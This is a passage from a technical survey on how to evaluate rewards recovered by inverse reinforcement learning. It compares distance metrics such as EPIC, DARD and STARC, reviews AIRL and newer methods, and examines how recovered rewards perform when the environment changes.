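EPIC's canonical form averages the reward over random pairs of states, most of which the agent could never move between. Including these impossible transitions makes sense if the dynamics might change in any way. But if the reward is a neural network trained on real trajectories, its training data contains no such transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room, and its output for them is close to arbitrary.

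Wulfe and colleagues addressed this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It replaces the random next states with ones that a model of the environment predicts:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)],

where S′ follows from s and S″ follows from s′. To show what this fixes, they built a reward that equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. In the bouncing-balls task, EPIC put it 0.64 from the true reward and DARD put it at 0, and policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward.

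The difference also matters for learned rewards. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, policies scored 82.3 when trained on a reward learned by regression and 32.8 when trained on one learned from preferences. Under random behaviour, EPIC ranked the preference reward as closer to the true one, with a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the regression reward. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances, 0.050 for the regression reward and 0.064 for the preference reward, were close together given the large difference in performance. The distances are better for ranking rewards than for judging how much worse one is than another.

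DARD assumes that the dynamics stay the same, so unlike EPIC, it isn't claimed to cover other environments. Wulfe and colleagues also found it sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, as happens in robotics with short time steps and smooth rewards. DARD can also still use impossible transitions, because S″ follows from s′ and may be unreachable from S′. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does, and two rewards that are both zero on every possible transition can still have a positive DARD distance.

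### STARC and two-sided regret bounds

Skalse and colleagues start from what the distance should tell us about regret. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics remove shaping and also S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. One way to do this is

C(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where V^π is the value of each state under some fixed policy π. In the corridor, let π be "always move right". The formula then turns the true reward into exactly the penalties for moving left. It leaves the penalties themselves unchanged, because a robot that always moves right never pays any, so V^π is zero. STARC next divides each canonical reward by its size, which removes scale, and measures how far apart the results are.

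A small STARC distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. Suppose an agent switches from any policy to another that scores at least as high under the recovered reward. The loss of true reward, as a share of the range of possible returns, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such switch, the loss is also at least another constant times the distance, so the worst-case regret is small if and only if the distance is small. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other measure with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

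EPIC has neither bound in this form. Its upper bound grows with the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the agent's choices barely affect how much reward it gets. Two rewards can also have a positive EPIC distance and still rank all policies identically.

The table compares five candidates with the corridor's true reward. The regret figures assume perfect retraining and equally likely starting cells. EPIC uses the six possible moves, and STARC uses the policy of always heading toward the charger, with Euclidean distances.

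| Candidate reward | Plain distance | Regret | EPIC (maximum 1) | STARC (maximum 2) | STARC after swapping the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, doubled | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward, using the cell actually reached | 2.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same penalties, attached to the "left" command | 2.86 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Logarithms of the action probabilities (β = 1) | 3.45 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 1.98 |
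| True reward with its sign flipped | 2.83 | 8.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

STARC correctly rates the attached penalties as equivalent to the true reward in the original corridor and as nearly its opposite once the controls change. But an experimenter who computes STARC only for the original corridor gets no warning of the second result. EPIC's distance of 0.26 is at least some sign of a problem, though it badly understates what happens after this particular change.

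Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. STARC's correlation rose to 0.873 when they replaced Euclidean distances with sums of absolute differences. Such choices affected EPIC even more, and one poor choice of how to normalise and compare its canonical rewards cut its correlation to 0.052.

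STARC distances are harder to compute in large environments because the values have to be estimated. In Reacher, the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should be 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The distance between the true reward and its negative should be 2, but the estimate was 1.71. Skalse and colleagues think this is probably because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise never cancels. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order, but a distance of 0.9 in a task like this may mean that the recovered reward is perfect.

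### Comparing rewards from sparse data

Sometimes the experimenter has reward values only for the transitions in a dataset. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between cells, but an agent that moves one step at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The sample version of EPIC divides its sums as if the dataset contained every transition, so missing transitions distort the canonical form.

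They demonstrate this with eight states and a reward of 1 everywhere, to which they add random shaping. All these shaped rewards are equivalent, so a given transition should always get the same canonical value, and it does when every transition is available. When about a third of the transitions are missing, the value's standard deviation is 2.84, and when about 77% are missing, it is 7.36.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over next states that actually follow from the sampled ones, and it adds four more terms to cancel the shaping that remains. They prove that its worst-case relative error from leftover shaping is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's, assuming that few of the natural next steps are missing. However, they define relative error by dividing by the number of terms in each formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD. Without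 that division, the bounds for SRRD and DARD are equal, so the evidence for choosing SRRD over DARD has to come from the experiments.

In 20 × 20 grids, SRRD recognised equivalent rewards from smaller samples than EPIC or DARD needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did hardly better than correlating the rewards without first putting them in canonical form. In a second test, Nyanhongo and colleagues represented different agents by rewards that were either recovered by IRL or written by hand, and used a nearest-neighbour classifier to identify which agent each reward came from. The classifier was significantly more accurate with SRRD than with EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and more accurate than with DARD in 24. This shows that SRRD can tell agents apart, but not that the recovered rewards were correct, since an IRL method that made the same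 mistake every time for a given agent would also make the agents easy to identify.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC because estimating values can take as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison is supposed to avoid. The objection is fair for large environments, but it hardly matters in a small test with a known reward, where a computer can calculate the values exactly.

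### Rankings for language models

A language model's reward usually applies to a whole response, so there is no sequence of states to shape. The equivalent ambiguity is a constant for each prompt: adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change which response is best. If the true and recovered rewards both give higher scores to easy prompts, they can correlate strongly across a dataset and still rank the responses to every prompt differently. The two rewards therefore have to be compared on responses to the same prompt.

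*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines pairwise accuracy as the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the recovered and true rewards put in the same order. Some benchmarks use a stricter version, in which the best response has to beat several others at once. Rank correlation also compares the two orders. Spearman's version correlates the responses' positions in each ranking instead of their scores, and Kendall's version, if there are no ties, is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. If the true order is A, B, C and the recovered order is A, C, B, two of the three pairs agree, so the accuracy is 67% and Kendall's correlation is 0.33. Both measures detect the swap of B and C, which retraining missed.

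These measures ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose one reward gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0.1 and 0. The pairwise accuracy is 100% because both rewards rank the three in the same order. But given a choice between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, an agent with the first reward takes B and an agent with the second takes the coin toss.

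Gaps also affect training. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward barely separates the responses a model is likely to give. The time needed to improve the model grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over those responses, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time 10 times longer. Rescaling the reward can't help if the large gaps are all between responses that the model almost never gives. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses in the wrong order.

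Accuracy also depends on the choice of pairs. Razin and colleagues warn that a standard benchmark can mislead when its responses differ from those the model produces during training. This is the Mirage problem again, because a recovered reward can agree with the true one on every benchmark pair and still be wrong on the responses that training will favour.

Pairwise accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some mistakes have little effect on training, such as a wrong score for a response the model rarely gives, and that others help. If the model is much more likely to give a mediocre response than the best one, training can stall around the mediocre response for a long time, and scoring that response too low steers the model away from it. Shang and colleagues built versions of accuracy that weight errors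 by the harm they do. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. Such weights suit someone who wants to train a good model, but someone who wants to know what reward an agent was trained on needs to count the helpful mistakes too.

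## How closely do recovered rewards match when the agent was trained well?

Recovering a reward should be easiest when the agent is close to optimal and its environment stays the same. Even then, few researchers compare the recovered reward with the true one. Most train a policy and report its score, and many of them use or try to beat adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017.

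### How AIRL works

Maximum entropy IRL has to solve for a new policy every time it adjusts the reward, which is impractical in a large environment. AIRL instead improves a policy a little at a time alongside the reward. This idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real examples. In AIRL, the real examples are the observed agent's moves, and a second policy, the learner, produces the fakes.

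The discriminator estimates the probability that a move came from the agent and not from the learner:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of making the move, which the method knows, and f is the function it has to learn. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment and records its moves.
2. The discriminator adjusts f so that it classifies the two sets of moves more accurately.
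3. The learner takes log D − log(1 − D) as its reward and improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The reward in step 3 simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The learner therefore maximises f plus a bonus for randomness, as a soft-optimal agent with reward f would.

Suppose the corridor robot moves right from cell 2 85% of the time, and the learner starts by moving right half the time. If both visit the cell equally often, the robot made 63% of their combined moves to the right (0.85 out of 0.85 + 0.5) but only 23% of those to the left. The learner's reward is then 0.53 for moving right and −1.18 for moving left, so it starts to move right more often. Once it does so 85% of the time, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and D is 0.5 for both moves. This means exp(f) equals the robot's probability of each move, so f is −0.17 for moving right and −1.88 for moving left.

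These are again the logarithms of the action probabilities, the reward that reproduces the robot's behaviour without showing where the charger is. For a soft-optimal agent with β = 1, they equal the advantage function, which is Q_soft(s,a) minus the soft value of the state. The advantage measures how good an action is compared with the agent's prospects in that state, so it combines the immediate reward with everything that follows under the current dynamics.

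To separate the two, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward term g and a shaping term built from a potential h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Their proof that this works assumes deterministic moves and a true reward r that depends only on the state. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the soft value. Setting f equal to it and rearranging gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)].

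The left side doesn't depend on where the agent goes next, so V − h must be the same for every state the agent can reach next from s. If the environment is decomposable, these equalities link all the states, so h is the value function plus a constant and g is the true reward plus a constant. This argument fails if g can also depend on the action, because g can then equal the advantage while h is zero.

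The result also relies on the agent being soft-optimal. The corridor robot is not quite soft-optimal, because it chooses actions using Q\* rather than the soft Q. With unlimited data, the state-only version would still fit the robot's behaviour perfectly, but it would return rewards of 0, 0.20 and 1.03 for the three cells (after adding a constant), when the true rewards are 0, 0 and 1.

### The 16-state problems

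Fu and colleagues compared the recovered rewards directly with the true ones on random 16-state problems where only one state gives a reward. The method stores a separate number for each state, or for each state and action, so there are no errors from a neural network. It computes policies by soft value iteration instead of trial and error.

The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, but the state-action version returned a shaped advantage function, which assigned rewards throughout the problem instead of only in the state with the true reward. When Fu and colleagues changed the transitions, a policy optimised for this shaped reward did only slightly better than random.

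This is good evidence that the split does what the theory predicts, even with random transitions, which the proof doesn't cover. But the conditions favored the method because the true reward depended only on the state, as the method assumed, and the problem was small enough to compute policies directly. Fu and colleagues also compared the rewards visually, shifting them to the same mean and plotting them side by side, without reporting a distance between them.

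### Imitation scores

Fu and colleagues next compared AIRL with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, on four simulated control tasks. They trained a demonstrator on the true reward, gave each method 50 demonstrations, and measured how much true reward the resulting policy earned. GAIL also trains a learner against a discriminator, but its discriminator has no special form. When training succeeds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every move, so it can't be used to recover a reward.

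| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,811.2 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 |

AIRL did better than GAIL on two tasks and worse on the other two, and Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. They present this as a good result, because many researchers had expected IRL to be less efficient than direct imitation. But it also means a method like GAIL can match AIRL's score without recovering a reward.

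The state-action version of AIRL had higher imitation scores than the state-only version on all four tasks, even though it tends to learn the advantage instead of the reward. Choosing between them by imitation score would therefore favor the version that is worse at recovering rewards.

The largest gap is on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the state-only version scored less than half as much as the version that also uses actions. Fu and colleagues don't discuss the drop. Action penalties may be part of the reason, since a state-only reward can't represent them. In the standard version of the task, the runner earns reward for forward speed and is penalized for strong motor commands. But the standard versions of the other three tasks have similar penalties, and the state-only version lost far less there, so the penalties can't fully explain the drop unless they matter much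 more in Half-Cheetah.

These scores also come from the policy trained alongside the reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the final reward may do much worse. Once the learner stops making a mistake, the discriminator is no longer trained on new examples of it, and f can stop giving that mistake a low reward. A new policy will make all the early mistakes again. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on the learner's moves from the previous 20 rounds. When Gleave and colleagues later retrained policies on AIRL rewards in PointMaze, they found that this didn't always help enough.

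### Video games

Tucker and colleagues tried AIRL on video games, where the state is a stack of images. With only the changes needed to handle images, it scored zero in the racing game Enduro, the same as random play.

One cause was overfitting. The discriminator compared the demonstrations with only the learner's latest 1,024 moves, and it could do this by memorising the demonstrations. Tucker and colleagues tested it on new games from the same demonstrator. It classified these as the learner's more than half the time, as expected if it had memorised its examples. Adding moves from earlier rounds greatly reduced the overfitting and brought the largest gain in Catcher, the block-catching game. Compressing the images before they reached the reward network also helped. On Enduro, the discriminator overfitted less with 1,024 compressed frames than with about 16,000 raw ones.

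With these changes, the Enduro policies learned to accelerate and stay on the road but still crashed into other cars. The scores don't show whether the reward or the policy was at fault.

### Diagnostic tasks

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of very simple tasks, each meant to expose one fault in an algorithm. They ran common algorithms 15 times on each task and scored the policies from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (optimal behaviour).

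In RiskyPath, the agent can reach a goal worth 1 in two steps by a safe route. A shortcut reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The original maximum entropy method (Ziebart et al., 2008) did poorly on this task. It gives each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, as if the agent could choose how chance events turn out. The later causal version, which assumes a soft-optimal agent, did well.

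In two other tasks, the agent can end the episode early or continue for up to ten steps. The reward for each step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the demonstrator when the reward was +1 but did worse than random when it was −1. A third implementation did the reverse. Each had a built-in bias toward long or short episodes that suited one of the tasks, so testing on only one task would have made some of them look successful. A reward recovered only up to a constant can have the same bias.

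The implementation mattered for AIRL too. In Parabola, the agent moves sideways at a constant speed and adjusts its height to follow a curve. One implementation of AIRL came close to the demonstrator's score, and another, based on Fu's own code, did worse than random. When the task was to walk to a nearby goal on a large grid, Fu's code did better than the other implementation's state-action version. Freire and colleagues mostly used default settings, so some of these differences might disappear with tuning. Even so, a single bad result for AIRL may be due to the code rather than the method.

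The most direct check on the state-only assumption is LargestSum, where the agent sees 50 numbers and has to choose the half with the larger sum. The reward depends on the choice, so state-only methods should perform poorly, and they did. Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action, matched the demonstrator, while most of the reward-learning methods didn't. DERAIL is useful for finding broken code, but all its scores come from policies, so passing its tasks doesn't show that a recovered reward is correct.

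### Looking inside a reward network

Another way to check a learned reward is to inspect it, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained their networks to predict the reward of each transition in a demonstrator's games, using the true rewards as training data instead of inferring them by IRL, which is a much harder problem.

In one small grid world, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which it then covers. Michaud and colleagues measured how sensitive the reward network's output was to each pixel and found that it mostly ignored the image from before the move. They suspected that the network had learned the shortcut of outputting 1 whenever no goal was visible, and tested this with images they made by hand. The network gave a reward close to 1 when they deleted the goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and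 close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them.

Michaud and colleagues also found that in the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network responded most to the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the network responded mostly to the ball. The researchers recommend removing the score from the screen in such tests. Policies trained on the learned rewards scored 712 points in Seaquest and 142 in Breakout, compared with 1,746 and 360 for policies trained on the true reward.

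These networks learned the wrong rule even though they were trained on the correct rewards, so there is little reason to expect better from IRL, which also has to infer the rewards. The networks' errors were almost undetectable on ordinary grid-world transitions, where the shortcut they learned agrees with the true rule.

Shaping can make a simple reward look complicated, which makes it harder to inspect. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore simplify a reward before inspecting it. They search for the potential Φ that makes the shaped reward either as sparse as possible, by minimising its average absolute value, or as smooth as possible, by minimising its change from one step to the next.

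In the corridor, the absolute values of the penalties for moving left add up to 3.42 over the six possible moves. Shaping can reduce this total to 1.8 at the lowest. One reward with that total pays 0.9 for every move that ends in cell 3 and nothing for the rest. The original pays 1 for every move that starts in cell 3, so the two differ slightly, but a reader can still tell from the shaped reward where the charger is.

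Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on rewards in 10 × 10 grids to which they had added shaping, either random or based on the distance to the goal. The method recovered something close to the original reward each time. They then applied it to rewards that AIRL had learned from demonstrations in the same grids. These learned rewards stayed noisy and hard to read, and they differed from the true reward by more than shaping could explain.

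This is one of the few direct examinations of what AIRL recovers, and it is less encouraging than the 16-state result, because the recovered reward was not the true reward in another form. However, Jenner and Gleave judged the match by eye, and their plots cover every possible transition. A demonstrator that heads straight for the goal reveals little about moves it never makes, so some of the noise may be ambiguity that no method could remove.

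### Poker and MountainCar

Recent methods score higher than AIRL, but the scores often measure the same thing as before. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) trains the learner partly to copy the demonstrator's actions directly, and adds noise to the learner's actions so that the discriminator keeps receiving a range of good and bad ones. The paper tests this on heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker, using more than a million recorded decisions from online games.

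They then trained new agents on the recovered rewards and played them against an agent trained on the actual winnings. The agent with the Hybrid-AIRL reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a fixed forced bet), and the one with the AIRL reward lost 693. Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable. The Hybrid-AIRL reward is clearly useful for training, but this isn't a known-reward test, because the demonstrators were human players, who may have cared about more than their winnings. The records also leave out every decision to fold. For poker, Silue and colleagues compared only behaviour, measuring how often the learner chose the same action as the human players and how much the retrained agents won.

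Silue and colleagues' simulated tasks use demonstrators trained on a known reward. In one task, MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They plotted which action each recovered reward favours at every position and speed. AIRL's reward favoured pushing right almost everywhere, and agents trained on it never learned to rock. The Hybrid-AIRL reward favoured different actions in different places, and agents trained on it reached the goal.

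That is better for control, but it isn't the true reward either. The standard task gives a reward of −1 for every step until the car gets out, whichever way it pushes. A reward that favours pushing left in some places and right in others describes the demonstrator's policy, as expected, since Silue and colleagues used the state-action form of AIRL.

If the experimenter supplies the true reward, Hybrid-AIRL can also train the recovered reward to match it. This improved the results in MountainCar, but a known-reward test is supposed to withhold the true reward from the method. The poker agents didn't have this help. Silue and colleagues also note that the amount of direct copying that gives the best policy during inference may not give the best reward for training a new agent, which is another reason not to choose a method by its imitation score.

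### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the recovered reward as a Python program, so the reward is readable from the start. The language model proposes several programs based on some demonstrations. An evolutionary search then keeps the programs that best separate the demonstrator's states from other states, using a score based on AIRL's discriminator. For up to 100 rounds, the language model revises programs using the states they misclassify.

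One published example rewards an agent for going to an object. An early version counted the task as done once the agent was within one cell of the target, and a later version required the target to be directly in front of the agent. Sapora and colleagues also found some failures by reading the programs, which would be much harder with a neural network. In a task where the agent must open two doors in order, the program often ignored the order, and in one where it must sort balls into rooms, the program sometimes ignored where the agent dropped them.

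On 20 tasks from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, the programs reached an accuracy of 1.0 with eight demonstrations per task. Accuracy here means ranking the demonstrator's states above the others, counting only the last state of each demonstration. It therefore tests whether a program identifies success, but not how closely its reward values match the true ones.

Sapora and colleagues also trained new policies on the programs. The table gives the share of episodes in which these policies succeeded on selected tasks. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task.

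| Task | Trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sort balls into rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Policies trained on the programs sometimes did much better than policies trained on the true reward. The true reward is given only for success, while the programs can also reward progress toward it, which makes learning easier. These higher scores are therefore evidence of helpful reward shaping rather than of an especially accurate reward.

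The last three tasks are a better test of inference. A language model may have seen the code of the public BabyAI tasks in training, so Sapora and colleagues invented these three to rule that out. GRACE never beat the true reward on them, and on the matching-door task it did much worse despite its perfect accuracy. Its reward program may have been wrong about some states outside the test set, or correct but hard to learn from. Comparing the program with the true reward on a broad sample of states would help show which.

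### A direct comparison

The 2026 paper *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* compares the recovered reward with the true one and also reports success rates. Its method does not alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. It first trains a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into actions like the demonstrator's. This network also gives the direction in which a small change would make an action more typical of the demonstrator. For a soft-optimal agent, Q_soft increases fastest in that direction, so the method can fit a Q function to these directions.

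This shows how Q varies between actions but not its overall level in each state, which is the shaping ambiguity again. The method picks the levels that keep the implied rewards small and sets the value to zero where episodes end. It then calculates the reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s′). Favoring small rewards should suit tasks in which most steps give no reward, but nothing in the demonstrations confirms that the method picks the right levels.

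The table shows how strongly the recovered and true rewards correlated on the same states and actions. The first number in each pair is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the second is Spearman's rank correlation.

| Task | Loop-free method | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.86 |
| Medium maze | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.74 |
| Large maze | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Robot kitchen | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.63 |
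| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.69 / 0.74 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.71 |
| Average | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.66 / 0.74 |

The loop-free method had the highest average of the nine methods tested and usually ran two to three times faster than the quickest alternative. An average correlation of 0.77 means the recovered rewards resemble the true ones but can still differ from them considerably.

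Some of the lower figures in the table could come from harmless shaping, which correlations don't remove. EPIC or STARC distances would help separate shaping from real errors, but the paper reports neither.

Recovered rewards can also correlate moderately with the true rewards but fail to separate good trajectories from bad ones. In the block-pushing task, the rewards from a method called Offline ML-IRL had a correlation of 0.45 with the true ones. When the researchers used those rewards to classify an equal mix of good and bad trajectories, 43% of the classifications were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

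## Do recovered rewards still work when the environment changes?

Researchers usually recover a reward instead of copying the agent's policy because the reward should carry over to new situations. A copied policy reflects what the agent did in one environment, so it may be useless if the agent's usual route is blocked or its body is damaged. A correct reward still describes the agent's goal and can be used to train a new policy.

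To test this, researchers recover a reward in one environment, change the environment, and train a new policy there on the recovered reward. They then measure how much true reward the new policy earns. For comparison, they train another policy on the true reward, and they often also test a policy copied from the original environment.

### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues ran two transfer tests of AIRL, an adversarial method that trains a policy and a reward together. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forces the point to go around on the left while AIRL learns the reward, and on the right afterwards. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" runs forward. The experimenters then shrink and disable its two front legs, so its old gait no longer works.

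The table gives the average true reward over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that judges whole trajectories instead of single moves.

| Source of the policy | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
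| Trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trained on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. Fu and colleagues plotted the state-only reward and found little shaping. They report that the state-action rewards rewarded the point for taking its old route, which the wall now blocked, and the copied policy also steered it that way.

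In the ant test, the state-only AIRL reward was the only recovered reward that got the disabled ant moving forward. The ant learned to turn to face forward and crawl on its two hind legs, which it can't have copied from the demonstrations because the original ant ran sideways. But it earned only 41% as much as the ant trained on the true reward. The policy training may have got stuck, or the recovered reward may have been inaccurate, perhaps because a state-only reward can't include penalties for strong motor commands.

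GAN-GCL's scores are less informative because it also did badly when nothing changed, scoring 460.6 on the ordinary ant compared with the demonstrator's 1,537.9. Its failures here may therefore have little to do with the change.

### Retraining with the wall left in place

The same doubt applies to AIRL's state-action reward, because Fu and colleagues report no scores for new policies trained on the recovered rewards in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues later made that comparison while testing their EPIC distance. They ran AIRL in the same maze task (PointMaze) to get learned rewards, then trained new policies with the wall in each position.

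They also trained two reward networks by easier methods, one by regression on the true reward's values and the other on comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, labelled using the true reward.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
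| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The state-only reward failed even in the original maze. A new policy trained on it there scored −27.3, while the policy trained alongside it scored −5.43. Moving the wall did not lower the score further. The reward couldn't train a good new policy in either maze, so someone who saw only the results with the wall moved would wrongly blame the new dynamics.

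This also casts some doubt on Fu and colleagues' explanation for the state-action reward's score. Their reward scored −31.2 with the wall moved, but Gleave and colleagues' scored about the same with the old route still open. A blocked route can't explain Gleave and colleagues' result, so it may not fully explain Fu and colleagues' either.

The regression and preference rewards used networks of the same size, and Gleave and colleagues trained policies on them in the same way. Both rewards worked well in both mazes. This shows that the network was large enough to represent a good reward and that the policy training could optimise one, so the likely cause of the failure is the inference.

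Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards were reasonable for the moves the learner made by the end of training, but not for the different moves a new policy makes. This would happen if the discriminator had forgotten the learner's early mistakes, which a new policy makes again.

Even so, "reasonable" may be generous. Converting the EPIC distances back into correlations gives about 0.35 between the state-only reward and the true one under random behaviour, and 0.46 under expert behaviour. For the state-action reward, the correlations are −0.20 and −0.73. The expert spends most of its time near the goal, where small differences can dominate a correlation, so the expert figures call for some caution. But neither reward seems to match the true one closely on the moves the demonstrator made.

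A reward can fail in a similar way when only the starting position changes. If every demonstration approaches a goal from the same side, a flexible network can learn to reward the demonstrated routes instead of the goal itself. A new policy that starts on the other side then gets no useful guidance.

### Why the two maze results differ

With the wall moved, the state-only reward scored −8.82 for Fu and colleagues and −22.7 for Gleave and colleagues, although both teams used AIRL on the same task. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since Fu and colleagues averaged five runs while Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five. Gleave and colleagues did not lack data either, since their demonstrations covered 100,000 time steps.

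The experiments also differed in other ways. Fu and colleagues made the reward a linear function of the state's features and used a neural network only for the shaping term, while Gleave and colleagues used networks for both. Fu and colleagues kept using the learner's earlier moves to guard against forgetting, but Gleave and colleagues don't list this among their settings. The teams used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Gleave and colleagues tuned the preference and regression methods but left nearly all of AIRL's settings at the defaults of an existing implementation. They say they wanted to evaluate distance measures, not reward learning algorithms.

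Neither paper changes these one at a time, so the cause is uncertain, but the linear reward seems a strong candidate. Where there is no data, a linear function continues the trend it has learned, while a network can take almost any value, including a false peak in some corner of the maze. If this is the cause, part of Fu and colleagues' success came from choosing a form of reward that suited the task. An experimenter who knows the true reward can choose well, even by accident, but someone studying an unfamiliar agent has less information to guide the choice.

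### Bus engines under changed conditions

Training a policy introduces error in both maze studies. In small enough problems, a computer can avoid this error by solving for the best policy exactly. *Simulation Studies*, published by the developers of econirl, a software library for estimating rewards from choices, reports simulations of this kind. It estimates a reward from simulated behaviour, then measures regret with nothing changed and after each of three changes: shifting a payoff, changing the dynamics, or penalising an action.

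econirl's *Bus engine replacement* (2026) uses a classic problem from economics. In each period, an agent either keeps a bus engine, at a cost that rises with mileage, or pays a fixed cost to replace it. The agents are soft-optimal, and each method sees 500 buses over 80 periods. econirl's *Fleet maintenance (multi-component bus engine replacement)* gives each bus three components that wear out separately, which raises the number of states from 20 to 216.

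The "policy error" column below shows the average distance between the estimated and true action probabilities. CCP (conditional choice probabilities) is a method from economics that estimates how often the agent takes each action in each state, then fits costs to those frequencies.

| Problem and method | Policy error | Regret, nothing changed | Payoff shifted | Dynamics changed | Action penalised |
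|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus: maximum causal entropy | 0.0075 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Bus: AIRL | 0.0528 | 0.0251 | 0.0261 | 0.0140 | 0.0025 |
| Bus: maximum causal entropy with a neural network | 0.0092 | 3.3450 | 3.2419 | 1.6305 | 0.0005 |
| Fleet: maximum causal entropy | 0.0095 | 0.0061 | 0.0061 | 0.0281 | 0.0908 |
| Fleet: CCP | 0.0288 | 0.0191 | 0.0194 | 0.1673 | 0.7239 |

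The single-engine results provide little evidence about transfer, because every method that did badly after a change had already done badly before it. Every method had its lowest regret when an action was penalised, so that change hardly tested them. The neural network's figures are also hard to reconcile, since a policy so close to the true one shouldn't have a regret of 3.35 in the environment where it was estimated. The network's reported cost parameters even imply that high mileage is a benefit. The regret may have been calculated from a different reward than the one that produced the policy.

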